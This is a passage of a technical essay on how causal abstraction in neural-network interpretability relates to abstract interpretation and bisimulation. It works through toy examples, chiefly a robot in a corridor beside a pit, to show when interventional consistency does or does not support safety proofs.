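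Suppose the network that finds the larger number has 3 and 1 as its base input and 10 and 3 as its source input. On the source, the first two hidden units are 7 and 0. If we insert these values while the network processes the base, the third unit is still 4, so the output is half of 7 + 0 + 4, which is 5.5. In the abstract model, the answer to whether the first number is larger is yes for both inputs, so replacing the base's answer with the source's leaves the output at 3, which doesn't match the network's 5.5.

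Geiger and colleagues present the yes-or-no model as a constructive abstraction of this network, but this calculation shows that the model does not satisfy their definition if we allow interventions on the merged variable. The hidden units carry the size of the difference as well as its sign, and the network uses both. If we stop before the value merge and keep the pair of numbers, the abstract model also outputs 5.5.

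*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of sampled interchange interventions after which the network and the abstract model give the same output. If the source is always the same as the base, the replacements have no effect, and the score is the share of ordinary inputs on which the two agree.

For the yes-or-no model, the ordinary score is 100%. With different sources, the outputs agree only when x₁ − x₂ is the same for the source and the base. If we draw all the numbers independently from a continuous range, such a match has probability zero, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 0%.

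Even a perfect score on every possible interchange intervention is a weaker condition than constructive abstraction. Lorenz and Tull show that if all the abstract variables agree after every interchange intervention, we get constructive abstraction restricted to values that the model itself produces. The accuracy score compares only the outputs, usually on a sample of interventions, so what a high score establishes depends on which interventions the sample contains.

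## Is abstract interpretation a special case of causal abstraction?

Abstract interpretation, a method engineers use to prove programs safe, is a special case of causal abstraction when it is *complete*. However, abstract interpretation only has to be *sound*, which is a weaker requirement. Geiger and colleagues call it a special case without this qualification, in a short remark after their definition of constructive abstraction.

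### Descriptions in place of sets

An ordinary run of a program follows one state at a time, whereas abstract interpretation follows a description of many states, so one calculation covers them all. A common kind of description is the interval. *Synthesizing Abstract Transformers* (Kalita, Muduli and colleagues, 2021) explains that an interval keeps only the smallest and largest numbers in a set. If we know that the robot is at position 1 or position 5, the interval is [1, 5], which also includes 2, 3 and 4.

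Two maps connect sets with descriptions. The abstraction α sends a set X of states to its most precise description, and the concretisation γ sends a description Y to the set of all states that fit it. So α({1, 5}) = [1, 5] and γ([1, 5]) = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. We write Y ⊑ Y′ if Y is at least as precise as Y′; for instance, [1, 5] ⊑ [0, 5]. The maps form a Galois connection if, for every X and Y,

α(X) ⊑ Y exactly when X ⊆ γ(Y).

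A description Y covers all the states in X exactly when α(X) is at least as precise as Y. Since α(X) is at least as precise as itself, it covers X, so X ⊆ γ(α(X)). Mapping X to its description and back may therefore add states, but it never loses any. Each map also determines the other. Given γ, for example, α(X) must be the most precise description that covers X.

Now let F(X) be the set of states that the system can reach in one step from X. An abstract step F# does the same job for descriptions. It is sound if, for every X,

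α(F(X)) ⊑ F#(α(X)).

The left side takes the step and then describes the result, while the right side describes first and then takes the abstract step. Soundness allows the right side to be vaguer, but it must still cover every state that the real step can produce. (We also assume that F# is monotone, which means that a vaguer input never gives a more precise output.)

The most precise sound step is α(F(γ(Y))), which takes all the states that Y describes, moves each one and describes the resulting set. If the robot goes left from somewhere in [3, 5], the possible positions change from {3, 4, 5} to {2, 3, 4}, which we describe as [2, 4].

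This formula defines the best answer but gives no practical way to compute it, because γ(Y) may be huge or infinite. Analysts therefore write shortcuts by hand, and these are easy to get wrong. Even for the absolute value of a number between l and r, the best interval runs from max(max(0, l), −r) to max(−l, r). Kalita and colleagues built a tool that finds such shortcuts automatically. When they compared its results with the handwritten shortcuts in two existing analysers, they found that four of the handwritten ones were unsound.

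### From one step to every reachable state

A safety proof has to cover runs of any length. Garoche, Kahsai and Tinelli (2012), in *Invariant Stream Generators using Automatic Abstract Transformers based on a Decidable Logic*, describe the usual method for transition systems. The analysis starts with a description of the initial states, applies the abstract step, merges the result with the previous description, and repeats both operations until the description stops changing.

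Suppose again that a guard blocks the robot's left action at position 1. The robot starts at position 2, and F covers both actions. The intervals are then [2, 2], [1, 3], [1, 4] and [1, 5], and another round gives [1, 5] again. Position 0 is not in this interval, so the robot never reaches the pit.

To see why, let I be the set of initial states, and let Y be a description at which the analysis can stop, so α(I) ⊑ Y and F#(Y) ⊑ Y. By the Galois connection, γ(Y) contains every initial state. By soundness, every step from a state in γ(Y) ends in a state that fits F#(Y), and therefore fits Y. Since γ(Y) contains every initial state and no step leaves it, it contains every reachable state. The set of reachable states is the smallest set with these two properties, so computer scientists call it a least fixpoint and say that soundness transfers to the fixpoint.

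In a corridor a million positions long, this analysis would need about a million rounds, and in an endless one it would never stop. *Widening* speeds it up by guessing that any bound that has moved since the last round will go all the way to its limit. When the range grows from [1, 3] to [1, 4], only the upper bound moves, so the next guess is "1 or more". The guard keeps the robot inside that range, so the analysis can stop. The guess needs no separate justification, because the argument above works for any Y that passes the two tests. But widening too early loses precision. When the range grows from [2, 2] to [1, 3], both bounds move, and widening then would give the whole corridor, including the pit, so analysts often delay it.

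An analysis that stops before it settles on a Y proves much less, because it describes only the states that the system can reach within a certain number of steps. Garoche and colleagues avoid this problem with analysers that produce sound facts about the system while the calculation is still running.

If no unsafe state fits the final description an analysis produces, the system is safe. Otherwise, the analysis raises an alarm, which may be false. For example, if a robot starts at position 1 or 5 and never moves, an interval analysis describes its position only as between 1 and 5. It would therefore raise a false alarm if position 3 were unsafe.

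### When the abstraction map gives a Galois connection

In their remark, Geiger and colleagues limit the claim to models without loops in which each abstract variable summarises a single concrete variable. They say that the abstraction map τ and its inverse form the Galois connection, and that the interventional consistency equation makes the abstract steps agree with the concrete ones. They give no proof. The test below is ours, but it uses several results from Ranzato and Tapparo.

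τ sends a single state to a single abstract state, so we first have to extend it to sets. Let α(X) contain the abstract states of all the members of X, and let γ(Y) contain every concrete state whose abstract state is in Y. Then α(X) ⊆ Y says that every state in X has its abstract state in Y, and X ⊆ γ(Y) says exactly the same thing. The two maps therefore form a Galois connection, as Ranzato and Tapparo also note. With the three bands, the descriptions are sets of bands. Position 2 becomes {near}, and going back gives {1, 2}.

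So this part of the remark is correct if one is willing to calculate with sets. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) says that doing so may not be feasible in practice.

It also requires τ to translate every state, which the causal definition does not. If τ leaves a state s untranslated, α({s}) is empty, and so is γ(α({s})). Since γ(α({s})) doesn't contain s, a safety proof could overlook that state. Adding an abstract value that means "untranslated" solves the problem, and Geiger and colleagues do this in a footnote to compare solutions.

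### Equality demands completeness

The rest of the remark concerns the steps. Suppose we may set the robot's state and action to any values and then let it take one step. For sets of states, interventional consistency then becomes

α(F(X)) = F#(α(X)) for every X.

This is the soundness condition with an equals sign. An abstract step that satisfies this equation is complete, meaning it loses no precision beyond what the description has already lost.

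The bands are sound but not complete. Here are the two sides for the action left, using the best abstract step:

| X | α(F(X)) | F#(α(X)) |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | {pit} | {pit, near} |
| {2} | {near} | {pit, near} |
| {1, 2} | {pit, near} | {pit, near} |

The right side always covers the left, so any safety proof based on the bands is valid. But the two sides differ in the first two rows, so the bands are not interventionally consistent. No other abstract step would make the two sides equal, because positions 1 and 2 again require different answers. Ranzato and Tapparo recall the general result that any complete abstract step for a given kind of description is the best one. Whether an analysis can be complete therefore depends only on the descriptions it uses and on the concrete step.

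Even a textbook analysis that keeps only the signs of numbers can fail the test. The sum of −1 and 1 is zero, but if we know only that one number is negative and the other positive, the sum could have any sign. As Ranzato and Tapparo point out, the analysis of signs is sound for addition but incomplete. It is complete for squaring, because the sign of a number determines the sign of its square. A causal model of addition has the same problem. If we set the inputs to −1 and 1 or to −1 and 5, the signs of the inputs are the same but the signs of the sums differ, so no mechanism that takes only signs as input can give the correct sign in both cases.

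### Intervals do not group states

Intervals are a problem for a different reason, because no map τ that groups positions can produce them. Each position has its own interval ([1, 1], [2, 2] and so on), so τ would have to put each position in its own group. The set {1, 5} would then be described by only the groups of 1 and 5, whereas its interval, [1, 5], also includes the positions in between.

Ranzato and Tapparo's criterion is that a kind of description comes from a grouping if and only if, whenever it captures a set exactly, it also captures the complement of that set exactly. Intervals capture {3} but not "anywhere except 3", so they don't come from a grouping. Descriptions can therefore contain information that no grouping contains. In one of their examples, five different kinds of description of the same four states all distinguish the same single states from each other, but only one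 comes from a grouping.

Descriptions such as "x is at most y" are another problem for the remark, because they relate two variables and the remark pairs each abstract variable with a single concrete one.

The bands and the intervals fail for different reasons. The bands come from a grouping but violate the causal equation. The intervals satisfy the set version of that equation for each of the robot's two moves, but they do not come from a grouping. They satisfy it because moving left or right never reverses the order of two positions, so the ends of the old interval become the ends of the new one, whatever lies between them.

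### A more generous reading

One could try to defend the remark by letting the concrete model calculate with sets. Its variables would then take sets of positions as values, and α would serve as τ. Intervals now fit the definition, because α maps all sets with the same smallest and largest members, such as {1, 5} and {1, 3, 5}, to the same interval. The inverse of τ is still not quite γ, because many sets map to [1, 5] and γ returns only the largest of them.

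The equation still requires completeness, though, and the interval abstraction is not always complete. For example, both numbers in {−3, 3} have absolute value 3, but if we replace the set with the interval [−3, 3], the absolute values fill [0, 3].

We could also restrict the interventions to sets that some description captures exactly, such as whole bands. For a single step, the equation then becomes α(F(γ(Y))) = F#(Y), which is true of the best abstract step by definition. But it can fail over two or more steps. If the robot starts somewhere in "far" and goes left twice, it moves from {3, 4, 5} to {2, 3, 4} and then to {1, 2, 3}, so it ends in "near" or "far". The best abstract steps lead from "far" to "near or far" and then to all three bands. An abstract step that is sound but vaguer than the best one fails the equation even for a single step.

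The remark is therefore correct for complete abstract interpretations if we let the concrete model calculate with sets. If τ has to act on single states, as in the robot example, the descriptions must also come from a grouping. An analysis that is sound but not complete is still a valid abstract interpretation, but it is not a constructive abstraction. The remark is about loop-free models and does not cover the repeated calculation that finds all reachable states, or the deliberate loss of precision in widening.

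### What completeness adds to soundness

If the abstract step is complete, alarms are reliable too. Ranzato and Tapparo recall that the repeated calculation then ends with exactly α(R), where R is the set of reachable states. So if the result of an analysis that groups states includes the group "pit", some run leads there. An incomplete analysis can also raise a correct alarm. Without the guard, for example, the robot can reach the pit, and the result of the analysis with bands includes it.

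Ranzato and Tapparo's main result goes beyond reachability. They call an abstraction *strongly preserving* for a logic if every formula is true of an abstract state exactly when it is true of the concrete states it stands for. To find out when this happens, they look at the states from which one step can lead into a given set X, and call the set of these states pre(X). Their condition on a grouping has two parts:

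- for each label, the states that carry it form a union of whole groups;
- if X is a union of whole groups, then so is pre(X).

Any grouping that meets this condition is strongly preserving for formulas built from labels, "and", "not" and "some next step leads to". The proof works through each formula from the inside out. The labels pick out whole groups, and each of the three operations turns whole groups into whole groups. Every formula is therefore true of all members of a group or of none, so the calculation on groups gives the exact answer. They also prove that a grouping meets the condition if and only if it is a bisimulation.

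For groupings, the second part of their condition is equivalent to the causal equation, and the proof takes only a few lines. Their condition looks different because the causal equation goes forwards from X to F(X).

Suppose the equation holds, and let s and s′ belong to the same group. Then α({s}) = α({s′}), so α(F({s})) and α(F({s′})) both equal F#(α({s})). The two states can therefore step into the same groups. This means that pre of any group contains either both states or neither, so it is a union of whole groups, as the condition requires.

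Conversely, suppose pre of every group is a union of whole groups. Then members of the same group can step into the same groups. So the groups that F(X) meets depend only on the groups that X meets, and we can define an F# that satisfies the equation.

If steps carry the names of actions, the same argument works for each action separately, so a grouping that respects the labels is complete exactly when it is a bisimulation. This is why forgetting the robot's wall colour passes both tests and the bands fail both, even though the bands are a simulation.

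Strong preservation alone does not show completeness, because the logic may be too weak to express a difference between states. Ranzato and Tapparo give an example with three states that all carry the label p. The only formulas are p, "some next step leads to p", and so on. Since every formula is true everywhere, any grouping of the states is strongly preserving, including one that is not complete.

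Another of their examples is a British traffic light, which cycles through red, red with yellow, green, and yellow. Suppose we group the first two states as "stop" and the last two as "go". One step from "stop" may lead to either group, so the grouping is not complete for single steps. Two steps always lead from "stop" to "go" or from "go" to "stop". The grouping is therefore strongly preserving for a logic that can only describe every second moment, although no transition system on the two groups is strongly preserving for that logic. A causal model can express this naturally. If it has an abstract variable for every second moment and none for the moments between, a mechanism that swaps "stop" and "go" satisfies the causal equation.

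### Replacing equality with inclusion

Abstract interpretation gets by with soundness, so it is natural to ask what happens if we weaken interventional consistency in the same way. The condition for every allowed intervention I would be

τ(Solve(M under I)) ⊆ Solve(N under ω(I)).

The abstract model N would have to include everything the concrete model M does, and might include more. For ordinary loop-free models with fixed inputs, inclusion amounts to equality, because each side contains exactly one solution. To make inclusion weaker than equality, we have to let an abstract mechanism return several possible values. A solution is then any choice of values that all the mechanisms permit.

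The bands now qualify. The mechanism for "near" and left permits both "pit" and "near", and the other combinations work in the same way. Earlier we checked by hand an intervention with three moves left and a jump to position 5 at time 2. The robot's positions were 2, 1, 5, 4, which translate to near, near, far, far. In the abstract model, the first step may lead to "pit" or "near", the intervention then sets the band to "far", and the last step may lead to "near" or "far". This gives four solutions, including the robot's actual sequence of bands.

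The same is true of every intervention that sets whole states or actions. To show this, we only need to check that, for each single step, the abstract mechanism permits the band where the robot actually ends up. Each value in the translated concrete solution then either comes from the intervention, which the abstract model copies, or results from a step the abstract mechanism permits.

This gives us a causal counterpart of over-approximation. If no abstract solution under ω(I) reaches the pit, no concrete solution under I does either. The guarantee covers more than an ordinary simulation does, because an intervention can put the robot in places that no run of the system would reach. For example, we can use the bands to prove that if someone lifts the robot into any "far" position at any time, it will still be out of the pit after its next step.

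In return, we can't always tell whether an intervention makes a difference, which is what many causal claims are about. If we put the robot in "pit" or in "far" and let it go left, the possible results are {pit} and {near, far}. These do not overlap, so the choice must make a difference to the real robot's band. If we put it in "near" or in "far", the results are {pit, near} and {near, far}. These overlap, so we cannot tell whether the choice makes a difference. For example, the robot ends up in "near" from both position 2 and position 3.

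A model in which anything may follow anything also satisfies the inclusion, but it explains nothing. Equality rules out such a model, whereas with inclusion one has to check separately how precise the abstract model is.

Writers on causal abstraction have usually relaxed the equation in another way, by measuring how far apart its two sides are. Geiger and colleagues define a score that can, for instance, average this distance over a distribution of interventions. In one of their examples, the abstract model predicts the last digit of a sum by adding the last digits of the two numbers. The prediction is 10 too high whenever the digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 pairs of digits, so the average error is 4.5. We can't work out the error for a particular pair from this average. An over-approximation would give two possible values, the sum of the digits and 10 less than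 that, which is less precise but always includes the correct digit.

*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) uses the largest distance between the predicted and real results over all interventions, instead of an average. If that distance is d, the real result is always in the set of results within d of the prediction, so the bound can be turned into an inclusion.

*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) deals with abstractions that merge values with different effects. It keeps the equality but changes how the abstract model calculates. Its algorithm fills in the missing detail with a reconstruction function, then applies the concrete mechanism to the result. The paper shows that the resulting abstract model is consistent, in an extended sense, with the concrete one on every counterfactual question that can be asked at the abstract level. A safety proof would need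 to account for every possible way of filling in the detail.

*Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement* (2024), which is about finding which event caused a particular outcome, probably contains the closest analogue of the inclusion condition. It replaces a "causal transition system" with an over-approximate version and maps concrete interventions to abstract ones. It allows only some abstract interventions, because others make no sense in the concrete system. It also builds an under-approximation by keeping only some of the recorded runs. An under-approximation is useful for existential properties, because if one of the runs it keeps reaches the goal, the real system can reach it too.

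## When does interventional consistency imply bisimulation?

For a deterministic world model, interventional consistency implies bisimulation if the allowed interventions can put the model into every possible internal state and a few other conditions hold. Without these conditions, an abstract model can pass every allowed test and still rule out an accident that the real system will have.

### The derivation

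Let the world model be z′ = f(z, a) and the abstract model y′ = g(y, a), with the same actions. We assume that:

- τ translates every internal state;
- the allowed interventions can set the whole internal state to any value, together with any action;
- the comparison includes the next abstract state;
- τ never merges states with different labels, so we can read the basic facts in a property off the abstract state;
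- the two sides of the consistency equation are exactly equal;
- the initial states correspond, which means that τ sends every concrete initial state to an abstract one, and every abstract initial state comes from a concrete one.

Choose any internal state z and any action a, and intervene to set the state to z and the action to a. The world model then moves to f(z, a), which translates to τ(f(z, a)). The corresponding abstract intervention sets the abstract state to τ(z) and the action to a, so the abstract model moves to g(τ(z), a). Interventional consistency makes the two results equal:

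τ(f(z, a)) = g(τ(z), a).

Since z and a were arbitrary, the equation from the bisimulation diagram holds for every state and action. Each model has exactly one step per action from every state, so pairing each z with τ(z) matches steps in both directions. Initial states and labels match by assumption, so every CTL* or mu-calculus property has the same truth value in both systems.

This is a functional bisimulation, because each concrete state has exactly one partner. In *Universal coalgebra*, a general theory of systems that change state, Rutten (2000) calls such a function a homomorphism and says that it preserves and reflects transitions. In *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026) apply the same idea to agents that learn by trial and error. Their condition combines the step equation, generalised to random steps,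 with a second equation requiring partners to produce the same observation. They prove that merging states satisfies this condition exactly when the merged states are bisimilar in the usual sense.

For the robot in the corridor, checking the abstraction that forgets the wall colour requires 18 × 2 = 36 tests, one for each pair of state and action. Each test lasts a single step, but together they prove the equation for runs of any length, because the robot follows the same f at every step.

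A constructive abstraction of the unrolled model meets some of the assumptions by definition. If each abstract state summarises the whole internal state at one moment, the definition used by Geiger and colleagues covers interventions that set the internal state to any value with a translation, and it compares complete outcomes exactly. But it does not involve labels, and it treats the first state as an input that anyone may set. A safety proof therefore also requires checking that the labels and the initial states match.

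### Six tests that all pass

We can test the three-band abstract model that was correct for position 2 but wrong for position 1 by running it for one step from positions 0, 2 and 5 only, ignoring the wall colour.

| Start | Action | Robot's new position | Its band | Abstract prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pit) | left | 0 | pit | pit |
| 0 (pit) | right | 0 | pit | pit |
| 2 (near) | left | 1 | near | near |
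| 2 (near) | right | 3 | far | far |
| 5 (far) | left | 4 | far | far |
| 5 (far) | right | 5 | far | far |

All six tests pass, so the abstract model is interventionally consistent for this list of interventions. In the abstract model, going left from "near" leads back to "near", so a robot that starts there and keeps going left never reaches the pit. But the real robot starts at position 2, moves to 1 and then falls in.

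The abstract model isn't even a simulation, because it has no run that matches near, near, pit. It also isn't a sound abstraction in the sense of abstract interpretation. So with this list of interventions, interventional consistency implies none of the verification relations.

The six tests cover every combination of a band and an action, but the step equation has to hold for every concrete state, which makes 12 combinations of a position and an action. The abstract prediction is wrong for three of these: left from 1, right from 1 and left from 3.

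Tests can also miss errors when a constructive abstraction ignores some concrete variables, because its interventions then do not set them. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. The output is on if a variable m is on, or if exactly one of two other variables, a and b, is on. The abstract model includes m but treats a and b as irrelevant. While a and b are equal, the output follows m, so every test on m passes. Changing a alone while m is off switches the output on, which exposes the error.

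One study compared more than thirty ways of scoring an abstraction on ten simulated systems, using both valid abstractions and deliberately broken ones. Only causal measures reliably distinguished the valid abstractions from the broken ones, and only if they also disturbed the variables that the abstract model ignores. The derivation avoids this problem by requiring interventions on the whole internal state.

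### Consistent models that leave out the pit

An abstract model can satisfy the step equation everywhere and still be useless. If we merge all 18 of the robot's states into one and let both actions lead from that state back to itself, all 36 tests pass, because every new state translates to the only abstract state. But we can't learn anything about the pit from this model, because the label "pit" holds for some of the merged states and not for others.

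A model with one state is obviously uninformative, but a model that looks informative can have the same problem. Suppose we keep the wall colour and forget the position. The abstract model then has three states, red, green and blue. It correctly predicts the colour at every future step under every intervention on the robot's state, but the colour has nothing to do with safety.

The bands have the opposite fault, since they preserve the labels but not the steps. Grosse-Wentrup, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Neuro-cognitive multilevel causal modeling*, separate the two requirements in a theory of how cognitive states relate to brain states. They treat a cognitive state, such as foraging, as a group of neuronal states. *Behavioural* causal consistency requires that setting the brain to any state in the group gives the same probabilities for the animal's behaviour. *Dynamic* causal consistency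 requires the same probabilities for the next cognitive state. Like the derivation above, both conditions use interventions that set the entire state at a given moment.

In a deterministic system, every probability is 0 or 1, so dynamic consistency becomes the step equation. If we treat behaviours as labels, behavioural consistency becomes the requirement that merged states have the same labels. Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues point out that behavioural consistency does not imply dynamic consistency, and the bands are an example. The reverse implication also fails, and the colour model is a counterexample.

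### Right labels, wrong next state

Comparing only the labels of the next state, instead of the abstract state itself, may save effort but can miss errors. Suppose an abstract model keeps all six positions and gets every step right except one. When the robot goes left from position 5, it moves to position 4, but the model leaves it at 5. Both positions have the label "goal", so comparing labels after one step finds no error from any starting position.

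In this model, a robot that reaches position 5 can go left forever without leaving the goal, but the real robot would be in the pit after five steps. Zhang and colleagues make the general point that a world model can predict the next observation correctly without satisfying their condition, although any model that satisfies the condition also predicts the next observation correctly.

We need to check the initial states separately. If the abstract model has exactly the right steps but starts at position 5 instead of 2, it still passes every test in which we set the state ourselves. But it wrongly implies that no run reaches the pit within four steps, when the real robot can get there in two. This matters for learned world models because a separate network, the encoder, often computes the first internal state from a camera image, and tests of f alone do not check the encoder.

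### States without a translation

The causal definition allows τ to leave some states untranslated, and runs may reach them. Suppose we translate only positions 2 to 5, and build an abstract model in which going left at 2 leaves the robot at 2. The abstract model is right about seven of the eight combinations of a translated position and an action. In the eighth, the robot goes left from 2 and arrives at position 1, which has no translation.

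That test fails under the causal definition, but an analyst might discard it because there is nothing to compare. The other seven tests pass, and the abstract model then seems to prove that the robot never gets closer to the pit than position 2.

A partial map can still be enough if we keep every test and the initial states have translations. Exact consistency then forces each step from a translated state to end in another translated state. A run that starts among the translated states therefore stays within them, and the derivation works as before on that part of the system.

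### Small errors and long runs

A robot stands two metres from a pit and slips one centimetre towards it at every step, even with its motors off. An abstract model in which the robot stands still is wrong by only one centimetre in any single-step test. If we accept errors of that size, the model passes from every starting point, yet it implies that a robot with its motors off will never fall into the pit, when the real robot falls in after 200 steps.

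To bound the error at all later steps, we would need a bound on the error of one step and would also need to know whether the system dampens errors or lets them grow. In this example the errors add up, and they could grow much faster in a system that magnifies small differences.

Exactness also matters when we stack one abstraction on another. Rutten notes that composing two homomorphisms gives another homomorphism, and Geiger and colleagues recall that the same holds for exact transformations. To learn about a real robot from a simplified version of the network it uses as a world model, we need one abstraction linking the world to the network and another linking the network to the simplified version. Without the first, a proof about the network would not carry over to the world. Researchers often train networks towards this first abstraction. Zhang and colleagues observe that two common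 training objectives, predicting the next internal state and predicting the reward, are the two parts of their condition when the observation is a reward.

Méloux and colleagues prove that the average error of a chain of inexact abstractions is at most the sum of the average errors of its links, if we measure errors in a particular way and choose compatible interventions at the different levels. This limits how fast errors grow with the number of levels, but not with the number of steps in a run.

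### Testing only from the initial states

We may be unable to set the whole internal state, or we may not care about states that the system never visits. A weaker condition uses only interventions on actions. It requires that, for every initial state and every sequence of actions of any length, the world model and the abstract model pass through corresponding states.

Let z be any state that the world model can reach, and choose a sequence of actions that leads to it. By assumption, the same sequence takes the abstract model to τ(z). After one more action a, the world model is in state f(z, a) and the abstract model is in state g(τ(z), a). The assumption also applies to this longer sequence, so τ(f(z, a)) = g(τ(z), a), which is the step equation at z.

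It therefore holds at every *reachable* state, so τ is a bisimulation on the reachable part of the system if the labels and initial states also match. That is enough for checking any property from the initial states, since no run visits any other state. The six-test model fails this condition because two moves left from position 2 lead to the pit, but the abstract model predicts "near".

The sequences have to include long ones. Take a corridor with positions 0 to 1,000, a pit at 0, and a robot that starts at 500. In the abstract model, a wall at position 1 stops the robot from reaching the pit. The two models agree on every sequence of up to 499 actions, which is more than anyone could test, and first differ when the robot goes left for the 500th time. If we have checked all sequences up to some length, only properties about that many steps carry over. Here we could conclude that no run reaches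 the pit within 499 steps, but not that no run ever reaches it.

In a finite system with n states, sequences of n actions are always long enough to test the equation at every reachable state. A shortest route to a state never visits the same state twice, so it takes at most n − 1 steps, and one further step tests the equation there. The robot can reach all 18 of its states within six steps, so the 128 possible sequences of seven actions are enough.

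Strictly speaking, a neural network also has a finite number of internal states, because a computer stores each number in a limited number of bits. But a hundred 32-bit numbers can together take 2³²⁰⁰ different values, so the bound is of no practical use.

### Comparing nothing but outputs

We can weaken the condition once more by comparing only the labels that the two models produce, and not their internal states, again for every sequence of actions of any length. If the labels always match, the two systems have the same traces. Both are deterministic and accept every action, so they are bisimilar, as we saw when comparing traces with bisimulation. *The SL synchronous language, revisited* proves the same result for a language whose programs run in step with one another.

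So exact agreement of outputs over all horizons is enough to transfer every property from the initial states. Agreement one step ahead was not enough to rule out the model that stayed at position 5. The longer comparison rules it out, because going left three times from position 5 takes the real robot out of the goal.

Matching outputs cannot confirm that the proposed τ is correct. The bisimulation pairs states reached by the same actions, and this pairing may differ from the one the analyst had in mind. Suppose the abstract model has the correct six positions and the correct steps, but τ swaps positions 4 and 5. If the abstract model starts at position 2, it still produces the right labels for every sequence of actions, and proofs about its runs are valid for the robot.

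This τ can lead to wrong predictions when someone uses it to read the robot's state in the middle of a run. If the robot is at position 4, τ maps that position to 5, and the abstract model predicts that two moves left will keep the robot in the goal. Those moves take the robot to position 2, which is outside the goal. A warning system that monitors the internal state therefore needs a correct τ, even though a proof about runs from the start does not.

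In an example from Méloux and colleagues, a system doubles its input x to get m, then adds 3. The proposed explanation triples x to get m, then takes two thirds of m and adds 3. Both output 2x + 3, but when x = 3, m is 6 in the system and 9 in the explanation.

Interchange interventions do not expose the mistake if we compare only outputs. If we replace m with the value it takes when x = 5, the system uses 10 and the explanation uses 15, but both output 13. The outputs also match for every other source input, so the interchange intervention accuracy is perfect. But the outputs can differ if we set m to the same number in both. With m = 6, the system outputs 9 and the explanation outputs 7.

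Changing τ to multiply the real m by 1.5 would repair the explanation without changing any of its mechanisms. The two models would then agree under every intervention on x and m. The explanation's only error was in how it matched its middle variable to the system's.

### What internal interventions add

Even when tests from the initial states are enough for proofs about runs, one reason to interfere with a model's internal state is that it makes the tests much shorter. For the robot without the wall colour, if we can set the state, we have to check 36 single steps, compared with 128 sequences of seven actions if we can only choose actions and compare abstract states.

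If we see only the labels, the number of tests may be far larger. We can bound it with the stages that Browne and colleagues use to find the coarsest bisimulation. At stage 0, the robot's 18 states and the abstract model's 6 states together form three groups, "pit", "goal" and neither. In a deterministic system, two states are still in the same group at stage k if they produce the same labels for every sequence of up to k actions. Each stage that changes the groups adds at least one, and 24 states can form at most 24 groups, so nothing changes after stage 21. Sequences of 21 actions are therefore always enough, but there are about 2.1 million of them. This is a worst case based only on the number of states and labels.

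The step equation can also be checked separately for each state and action, so a failure shows exactly where the abstract model is wrong. A mismatch at the end of a long run, by contrast, might come from any step in the run.

Internal interventions also cover states that no input produces. In another example from Méloux and colleagues, a middle variable can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, but the inputs only produce 0 and 2. In the correct explanation, the output switches on when the variable is at least 2, while in a faulty one it switches on when the variable is at least 1. The explanations differ only when the variable is 1, so no input distinguishes them, but setting the variable to 1 does.

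Whether such a difference matters depends on what might disturb the system. It is harmless for a robot that runs undisturbed from its initial state. But if someone can move the robot to another position, or an engineer steers a network by editing its activations, the system may enter states that its own steps would never produce. Similarly, a world model that receives a new camera image every second gets a new internal state from each image. Tests on actions alone would cover this case only if we counted every state the encoder might produce as an initial state.

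### Two inputs that always agree

Unreached combinations of values also lead to a puzzle about causal theories of interpretability. Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂. A hidden unit copies x₁, and the output copies the hidden unit. x₂ has no effect on the output. Suppose also that the inputs are always equal, so the only possible cases are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

The abstract model is a chain of three variables in which each variable after the first copies the one before it. We match the hidden unit with the second variable and the output with the third, but we match the first with x₂ instead of x₁. This ought to be wrong, because it implies that x₂ causes the output.

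The consistency tests do not detect the error. There are six tests, because for either pair of inputs we can leave the hidden unit alone, set it to 0 or set it to 1. For instance, if the inputs are (0, 0) and we set the hidden unit to 1, the output becomes 1. Translating the result gives 0, 1, 1 for the chain, which matches the abstract model. The results match in the other five tests too.

If the inputs x₁ and x₂ could differ, the error would be visible. For x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the abstract model predicts 0, 0, 0, but the network's values translate to 0, 1, 1.

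Someone who believes that x₂ causes the output will make the wrong prediction as soon as the inputs differ. If the inputs are always equal, the two models give corresponding results in every case that can occur, so one could argue that the chain is a valid abstraction. But mechanistic interpretability is supposed to find out *how* a network computes its output, partly so that we can predict what it will do with new inputs. For example, if we discover that a network adds two numbers, we can predict its answer for numbers we never tried.

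Attaching a condition to the explanation, such as "valid only when x₁ = x₂", would prevent the wrong predictions. The explanation would still misdescribe the mechanism, because x₂ does not cause the output.

The reply is convincing about explanation, but it does not undermine the derivation of bisimulation, which requires interventions that set the whole state to every value. Those values include (1, 0), and the chain fails that test. If such interventions are unavailable, there can still be a bisimulation on the reachable states, but it does not show which internal variable is causally responsible.

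Suppose the robot's internal state stores its position twice, and at each step the robot computes both new copies from copy A. If τ reads copy B, every sequence of actions from the start gives the right abstract positions, because the copies always agree. A proof that no run reaches the pit would be valid. But if an engineer sets copy B to 5 while copy A is 1, and the robot then goes left, the abstract model predicts position 4 but the robot is in the pit.

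*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched perfectly with any algorithm if the map τ from network to algorithm may be arbitrarily complicated. This doesn't undermine the derivation, because a complicated τ carries properties over as reliably as a simple one when the step equation holds exactly at every state and the labels and initial states match. But a complicated τ may do most of the computing itself, in which case the match is poor evidence that the network works like the algorithm.

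## Does bisimulation imply interventional consistency?

Bisimulation does not in general imply interventional consistency. A bisimulation compares the steps that two systems take when nobody interferes with them. An intervention either puts a system into a state that its own steps might never reach, or changes the rule by which it moves. Two systems can therefore match at every step and still react differently to an intervention. The implication holds if the abstraction map works on each group of variables separately and the step equation is true at every setting, including those that never occur without intervention.

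### Two machines that differ only when someone interferes

Two machines each hold two bits and a lamp. At every step, each machine keeps its bits and updates its lamp. The copy machine lights its lamp if the first bit is 1, and the AND machine lights its lamp if both bits are 1. Both machines start with the lamp off and the two bits equal, and the only label is "lamp on".

Each machine can reach just three states: both bits 0 with the lamp off, both bits 1 with the lamp off, and both bits 1 with the lamp on. Pairing each of these with the same state of the other machine gives a bisimulation, because the AND of two equal bits equals either bit. Every CTL* property therefore has the same truth value in both machines. For example, in both machines a lamp that is still off after one step stays off forever.

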